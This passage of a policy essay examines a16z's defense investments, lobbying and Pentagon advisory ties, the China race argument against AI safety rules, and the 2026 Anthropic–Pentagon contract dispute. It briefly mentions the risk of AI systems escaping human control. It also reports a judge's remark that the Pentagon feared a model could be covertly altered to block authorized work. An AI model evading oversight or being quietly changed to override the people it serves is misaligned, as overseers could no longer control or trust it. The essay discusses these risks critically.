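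The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they totaled $18 billion. Follow-on production agreements grew from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in fiscal 2024, only about 12 percent of that year's total. Most of the money still went to research and prototypes, so Boyle's old complaint about the lack of real orders still applied. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements a preferred way to buy software.

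Oversight of these agreements did not keep up. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had, what they were worth or which had moved to production. Congress's auditors found in September 2025 that the department's data were still poor. Congress receives an annual list of the agreements, but the public does not, and the usual federal spending database omits them. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon procurement under Obama and encouraged the use of these agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin that they carry a risk of corruption and of contracts too badly written to hold a company to its promises. Neither he nor the auditors identified a corrupt deal involving a16z's companies.

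### Lobbyists, former officials and advisers

In 2022 Boyle told Noahpinion that her side wanted to "educate" officials, not lobby them. *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* found that the firm's lobbying disclosures listed the annual defense bill by the third quarter of 2023. The firm has kept lobbying on it since. Other companies spend far more on defense lobbying. The Bulletin studied nine AI companies with Pentagon business, a group it chose separately from a16z's portfolio. Their defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, and donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work in the last fiscal year. The prime contractors still far outspend these companies.

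Hiring may matter more than these sums. Schwarz, drawing on a New York Times investigation, counts more than 50 former Pentagon officials at venture firms. Brenes and Hartung explain that the job suits former officers because the law doesn't treat them as lobbyists, so they escape the usual limits on lobbying their old offices. a16z has taken on a retired general, Bryan Fenton, as a special advisor to American Dynamism, and its *Welcome General (R) Bryan P. Fenton* lists "the realities of government adoption" among the subjects he will help with. The hiring isn't confined to one party. Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026) reported that the firm hired Neuberger, a senior Biden official, because it lacked people with her relationships with foreign governments.

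Officials who know how the Pentagon works can help a good product reach soldiers, and startups that didn't hire them would leave the market to the prime contractors, which have hired such people for decades. The same knowledge can also win an order for a poor product, so a list of hires isn't enough to show which has happened.

Andreessen's appointment to the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board gives the critics a more direct link. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026) reported that the Pentagon named him on June 29, 2026. The board advises the defense secretary and other senior officials on strategy. Hegseth had removed all its previous members in April 2025. a16z holds stakes in Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI, all of which have Pentagon contracts. Board members serve without pay, and an official notice requires their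 advice to be "free from conflict of interest", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*.

Andreessen reports his financial interests on a confidential form, so the public can't see what he declared or whether he promised to stay out of certain discussions. The Pentagon's *Cautionary Guidance and Disqualification* (2026) sets out the criminal law that bars part-time advisers classed as special government employees from taking part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, those of their general partners or those of an organization they help run. If Andreessen has that status, he would be barred from working on an Anduril contract. He might still be allowed to give broad advice to buy more autonomous weapons, which could be worth more to a16z than any single contract.

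Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, asked whether such appointees are there "to raid the cupboards" for information useful to their employers. Raw Story reported that neither a16z nor the Pentagon responded to questions about the appointments. There is no public evidence that Andreessen has steered an order, and most of the rise in Anduril's federal funding since the change of administration came before he joined the board.

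The board has had such problems before. In 2003, nine of its 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over the previous two years, and its chairman resigned amid accusations of a conflict of interest. Responsible Statecraft, which the Quincy Institute publishes, found that at least eight of the 15 new members have close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. That count includes Norm Coleman, a lobbyist for Saudi Arabia, so the headline that half the board "works for military industry" overstates the evidence.

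In November 2026, watchdog groups sued over another panel, Project Meridian. Hegseth created it to identify future weapons, and Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey lead it. *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* (Forster, 2026) reported the claim that the panel breaks the law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and open. The suit cites roughly $25 billion in defense contracts for Anduril and $8 billion for SpaceX. a16z owns part of both companies but doesn't run the panel, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove their case.

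### The case for reform

a16z's fullest reply came in September 2025, when Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025), in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, argued that the existing system was already failing the public. Weapons arrive late and over budget, they wrote, and some key munitions would run out within a week of a war against an equal power. They blamed "Soviet-style central planning" and more than 5,000 pages of regulations, which they said had removed the profit motive and driven companies away.

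They proposed that the Pentagon buy commercial products first and manage related weapons as a portfolio, so that it could move money to whatever works. They also wanted it to judge companies on merit instead of incumbency, apply lighter rules to a wider category of newcomers, and reward procurement officials for taking sensible risks. They expected these changes to bring more competition, lower costs and new factories.

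Their critics accept much of the diagnosis. Brenes and Hartung call the prime contractors bloated and note that the F-35 fighter took 23 years to go from conception to approval for full production. They also found no evidence that the mergers of the 1990s saved the public any money. But the primes plainly still have a profit motive. The Financial Times expected them to generate $26 billion in cash flow by 2026. The better complaint is that they can make money even when their work is slow and expensive.

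Much of the program soon became policy. Congress moved procurement officials from single programs to portfolios, and in November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Palantir, Anduril and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had been making demands similar to a16z's, some of them for years, so the outcome is clearer evidence of the industry's influence than of the firm's.

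Supporters of venture funding also say that private investors, not taxpayers, pay for failure. For example, Rebellion Defense, a startup that Schmidt backed, raised $150 million and reached a $1 billion valuation, but failed to win the contract its future depended on. Brenes and Hartung concede that its losses were "exclusively private", whereas taxpayers cover the overruns when a prime contractor is late. This is an advantage over paying a contractor's development costs.

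The protection weakens once the military depends on a company. Brenes and Hartung fear that the government would bail out a startup holding a large contract, and Schwarz warns that a supplier that keeps the rights to its software could charge whatever it likes for updates. Defense startups also receive public money earlier than the argument implies, through research grants and a Pentagon office that can lend to them or guarantee their loans. Roberto González, a professor at San José State University who studies military technology, compares the boom to the California Gold Rush. He told the Bulletin that many startups will fail, but "the pot can just keep growing" as long as taxpayers can be persuaded to fill it. Investors who lose money on one company can still profit from a larger budget through another.

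The promise that competition saves money has the least evidence for or against it. Ulevitch and his coauthors cite NASA, which cut costs by buying from private launch companies, but a rocket launch is easier to price and test than a swarm of drones. An Other Transaction agreement, which startups favor, also lets a winner go into production without competing again, so it can reduce competition when the most money is at stake. Boyle herself earlier advised the Pentagon to pick a few winners. Because the Pentagon has kept poor records of these agreements, nobody can yet compare their prices and results with those of ordinary contracts across the department.

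## The charge that an AI race pushes safety aside, and the replies

a16z's case for buying weapons quickly leans heavily on the threat from China, and its founders use the same threat to argue for building AI quickly. Critics object that this makes safety rules look like a danger to the country. The charge fits the founders better than it fits Boyle, whose public record on AI safety is thin.

### What Boyle has said about AI

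Boyle made her clearest remarks on the AI race in questions to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. She interviewed him at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit in early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the recording, The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), she says that Washington understands AI as "zero sum", meaning that one country's gain is another's loss, while Silicon Valley likes to think everyone can gain. She asks Karp how he would explain this to the people building large language models, and later how America could "win this AI race against the PRC", the People's Republic of China.

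Karp's answers were broader than Boyle's questions. He warned that if AI companies took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, the government would end up nationalizing them. He also asked what privacy means once technology can infer what people do at home, and he suggested that companies agree on common rules, as Hollywood did with film ratings. Boyle pursued neither point. After his remarks on privacy, she returned to how the Pentagon could keep leading on AI. She did not mention accidents or loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop an AI system.

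Boyle's conversation with Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, adds little. *Sarah Rogers* (Rogers and Boyle, 2026), a16z's summary of it, lists "censorship and overregulation" among the risks they discussed, but attributes the phrase "AI with a Western soul" to Rogers. The other recent work on Boyle's a16z page mostly covers defense and industry, though one episode is about using AI agents at home. Boyle clearly accepts that there is a race, but she hasn't used it in these conversations to oppose any particular safety law.

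Andreessen has urged America to win "global AI technological superiority" so that a darker Chinese vision doesn't displace the American way of life. Arjun Panickssery quotes this passage in *China Derangement Syndrome* and replies that China is not going to invade and topple the United States.

### Testing the race argument

The AI race argument holds that the United States must build and deploy AI fast because China will otherwise lead. As a case against safety rules, it depends on four premises:

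- China will not slow down, whatever America does.
- Safety rules would slow American builders enough to matter.
- A lead would bring lasting security.
- Coming second would be worse than the accidents or loss of control that haste makes more likely.

China is certainly competing, but differently from America. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow." He says China accepts weaker models for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to get AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than America does. That supports the premise of a race in weapons and manufacturing. The premise is less certain for the most advanced models, because China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without falling behind. Alexander thinks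 American caution could strengthen the cautious side of that debate. Even Pause AI, which he calls the most extreme group of its kind, mainly wants an international treaty that China would also have to sign. Nobody knows whether China would sign, but a government that assumes it never will has no reason to propose a treaty.

Alexander mainly disputes the claim that safety rules would make America lose its lead. He considers bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which focus on the biggest developers and call for them to publish safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government about any that could. Two nonprofits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, and he assumes a company would spend $25 million on the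 same work. He guesses that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost.

People at AI labs told him that staffing, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next. He also estimates that America has ten times China's computing power. If training costs 2 percent more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best (10 ÷ 1.02).

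Selling advanced chips to China would change the balance far more. Alexander cites projections for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which America adds 31 times as much new computing power as China if smuggling stops, 10 times as much if it continues, and about twice as much if there are large legal chip sales. He accuses opponents of safety rules, such as the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, of worrying about the race while supporting those sales. The accusation doesn't fit everyone at a16z. Martin Casado, a general partner, argues against most new AI rules, but he wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that limits on chip exports have had "limited but likely positive outcomes" for the United States.

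Some of Alexander's readers thought his 1 percent was far too low. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that tracking chips would require companies to re-engineer how they sell chips and run data centers. Another pointed out that some safety advocates want to cap the computing power used in training, which would become a greater burden as companies installed more chips. Alexander's figure seems reasonable for testing and disclosure, the measures legislators were debating, but it doesn't measure the effect of a cap or a pause that America adopted alone.

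In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty* (Hartung, 2025), William Hartung of the Quincy Institute criticizes Karp for wanting a new Manhattan Project to keep "exclusive control" of the best battlefield AI. Hartung answers that China has the resources and talent to compete. He recalls that opponents of international control over nuclear technology in the 1940s believed America could stay permanently ahead. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and he credits luck as much as design for the absence of a devastating war. The comparison is a good argument against expecting a permanent lead, but a temporary lead could still decide a war fought while it lasted.

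Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but being early with it didn't make anyone ruler of the world, and every developed country now has it. AI might be different if it could do research, because the leading country could then pull ahead in every other technology. This is the strongest argument that a lead would last. But AI that can rapidly improve technology, including AI, is also what people worried about loss of control fear most. So anyone who expects the race to be decisive for this reason has more cause to want safety rules.

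That leaves the choice between coming second and risking a catastrophe. Suppose a rule makes a catastrophe one percentage point less likely and a Chinese lead one point more likely. The rule is worth having if the catastrophe would be worse than a Chinese lead. If the rule makes a Chinese lead only a tenth of a point more likely, it is worth having unless that lead would be more than ten times as bad as the catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but Alexander's estimate of the costs suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for the rules he considers.

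Boyle's term "zero sum" makes this comparison hard to see, because America and China could both lose if an AI system escaped everyone's control.

### Autonomous weapons

a16z's American Dynamism practice applies the race argument to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. On its web page, it promotes one item by warning that China already builds such weapons at scale, and that America must either get there first or let Beijing set the rules of war. America can hardly be first if China already builds them at scale. A more plausible worry is that a country without such weapons would have less say over how others use them.

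Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nonprofits and academics, objects that the technologies "reduce living people to data points". The coalition and other opponents also argue that military secrecy makes AI systems, whose workings are already hard to inspect, even less accountable. Hartung adds that complex software may fail in real combat, and that governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. He quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, as saying "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose", and expects the demand for speed to weaken the Pentagon's promise of human control.

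Kendall's statement is the strongest argument for both sides. If he is right, an army that insists on human approval could lose to one that doesn't, and American restraint alone would not keep such weapons off the battlefield. But the same competitive pressure would push America to remove people from decisions even where its own officials want to keep them, and faster weapons do not by themselves ensure that armies follow the laws of war. Kendall has since told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that armies adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, and that the task is to manage it and make sure those laws still apply.

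Emile Ayoub, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Bulletin that leading AI companies have gained influence over security policy by "framing too much regulation as a national security liability". Federal policy has moved toward less regulation. The Trump administration scrapped Biden's executive order on AI safety and tried to stop states from regulating AI. Trump later signed an order, which Sacks had helped soften, asking companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new models before release. These actions don't show how much the companies' warnings mattered, since the administration had its own reasons to dislike regulation.

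### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested these arguments. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

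In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

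Boyle was referring to this news when she told Karp that America's adversaries were watching "contracting wars that are playing out in press releases". She presented the dispute as a problem for the race and did not discuss the two limits. One of them, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, would deny a powerful tool to the kind of "censorious and authoritarian state" she had warned of a year earlier.

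The race argument also does not clearly support the Pentagon's response. Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude was key to its preparations for the strike on Iran. Palantir's military software also relied on such models. By removing Claude, the Pentagon gave up a model it had just used in a war and had to replace it. As of September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

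Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 at OpenAI took Anthropic's side, signing a letter that asked their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". OpenAI said its technology would not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That spring, Google and OpenAI signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, as did SpaceX, in which a16z holds a stake. The Bulletin found little public detail about the terms, so outsiders can't tell how far the companies kept to the limits their employees wanted.

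Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

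On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Vincent reported on October 21 that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". As of November 20 the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Samuel Morse (2026) expected it to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

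Ulevitch gave the fullest defense of the Pentagon's position from within American Dynamism. He told Hoffman in March that he could not imagine putting himself in Amodei's situation. He said he did not want to be the person the military calls to ask whether it can "hit the enter button", and added, "But I also don't have a God complex." He argued that a technology executive shouldn't have the last word on how a country uses its weapons. Voters elect leaders, leaders make laws and oversee the military, and he trusts that system. He applies the same reasoning to Flock Safety's cameras, which he says some communities will accept in exchange for less crime.

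This is a serious argument about democracy, since nobody elected Amodei. But Anthropic had written its two limits into a contract in advance, which is different from approving each strike, and the Pentagon was free to refuse those terms and buy from someone else. Ulevitch's scenario is closer to Katsas's fear that the company might change the model to enforce its own views. Ulevitch's trust in oversight is also easier to share for police cameras than for classified AI, because residents can see a camera and complain to the city council but can't vote on a military use they never learn about.

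### a16z's case against regulating development

a16z's AI policy comes mainly from its founders and from staff outside American Dynamism. CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026) introduces Ramaswamy as the firm's chief legal and policy officer and Perault as its head of AI policy. The firm wants the law to go after harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The reasoning is that a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them harmless, and its developer can't foresee them all. Someone who commits fraud with AI has still committed fraud, and prosecutors can already charge them.

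Casado wants policymakers to test any new rule by looking for "marginal risk", a new kind of risk that existing policy can't handle. Early internet worms met that test because they were a new form of attack, and countries that relied more on computers were more vulnerable to them. Governments had to change their approach to security. He says research has not yet established comparable risks from AI, and that decades of policy already cover computer systems. He cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many people called too dangerous to release, and says far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also notes that deepfakes did not noticeably sway the 2024 presidential election. He concludes that the best policy for human welfare may be to invest aggressively in AI.

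Those examples are fair warnings against panic, but Casado wrote in December 2024, and the absence of harm from weaker models is little evidence that models that now help plan military strikes are safe. His demand for evidence also supports some of the rules the industry resists. Requiring developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, is one way to get that evidence. Waiting for proof works less well when the harm could be catastrophic, because the proof may not come until the catastrophe happens.

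Regulating how AI is used has a similar gap. It works when a person misuses a model, because there is someone to punish, but it offers little protection if the system does something nobody intended. And if harmful uses are the right target, mass surveillance and autonomous killing are obvious candidates for regulation. Ulevitch would leave those limits to elected leaders, which is consistent with a16z's approach only if those leaders set them.

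The firm's remaining argument is that regulation can protect the large companies it was supposed to restrain, because they can hire lawyers and testers to comply with a complicated law and a startup may not be able to. Casado calls this "regulatory capture". Alexander agrees that some rules work this way. He criticizes Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. He thinks such laws help China more than safety testing does, because they slow the everyday adoption of AI, which is where China hopes to win. But the safety bills he defends apply to the largest developers, so the small-company argument has much less force against them. The Colorado law also shows that regulating uses can burden small companies more than regulating development, depending on how legislators write the rules.

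Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argued in June 2026 that a16z's politics had been more about access than AI policy. The firm clearly has access. Vance opened its summit in 2025, and Andreessen now advises the Pentagon. But a firm that wants to change policy also needs access, so outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. Chip exports would be a better test. Casado saw merit in restrictions that the administration has repeatedly proposed to loosen, and a16z could lose some goodwill in Washington by defending them now.
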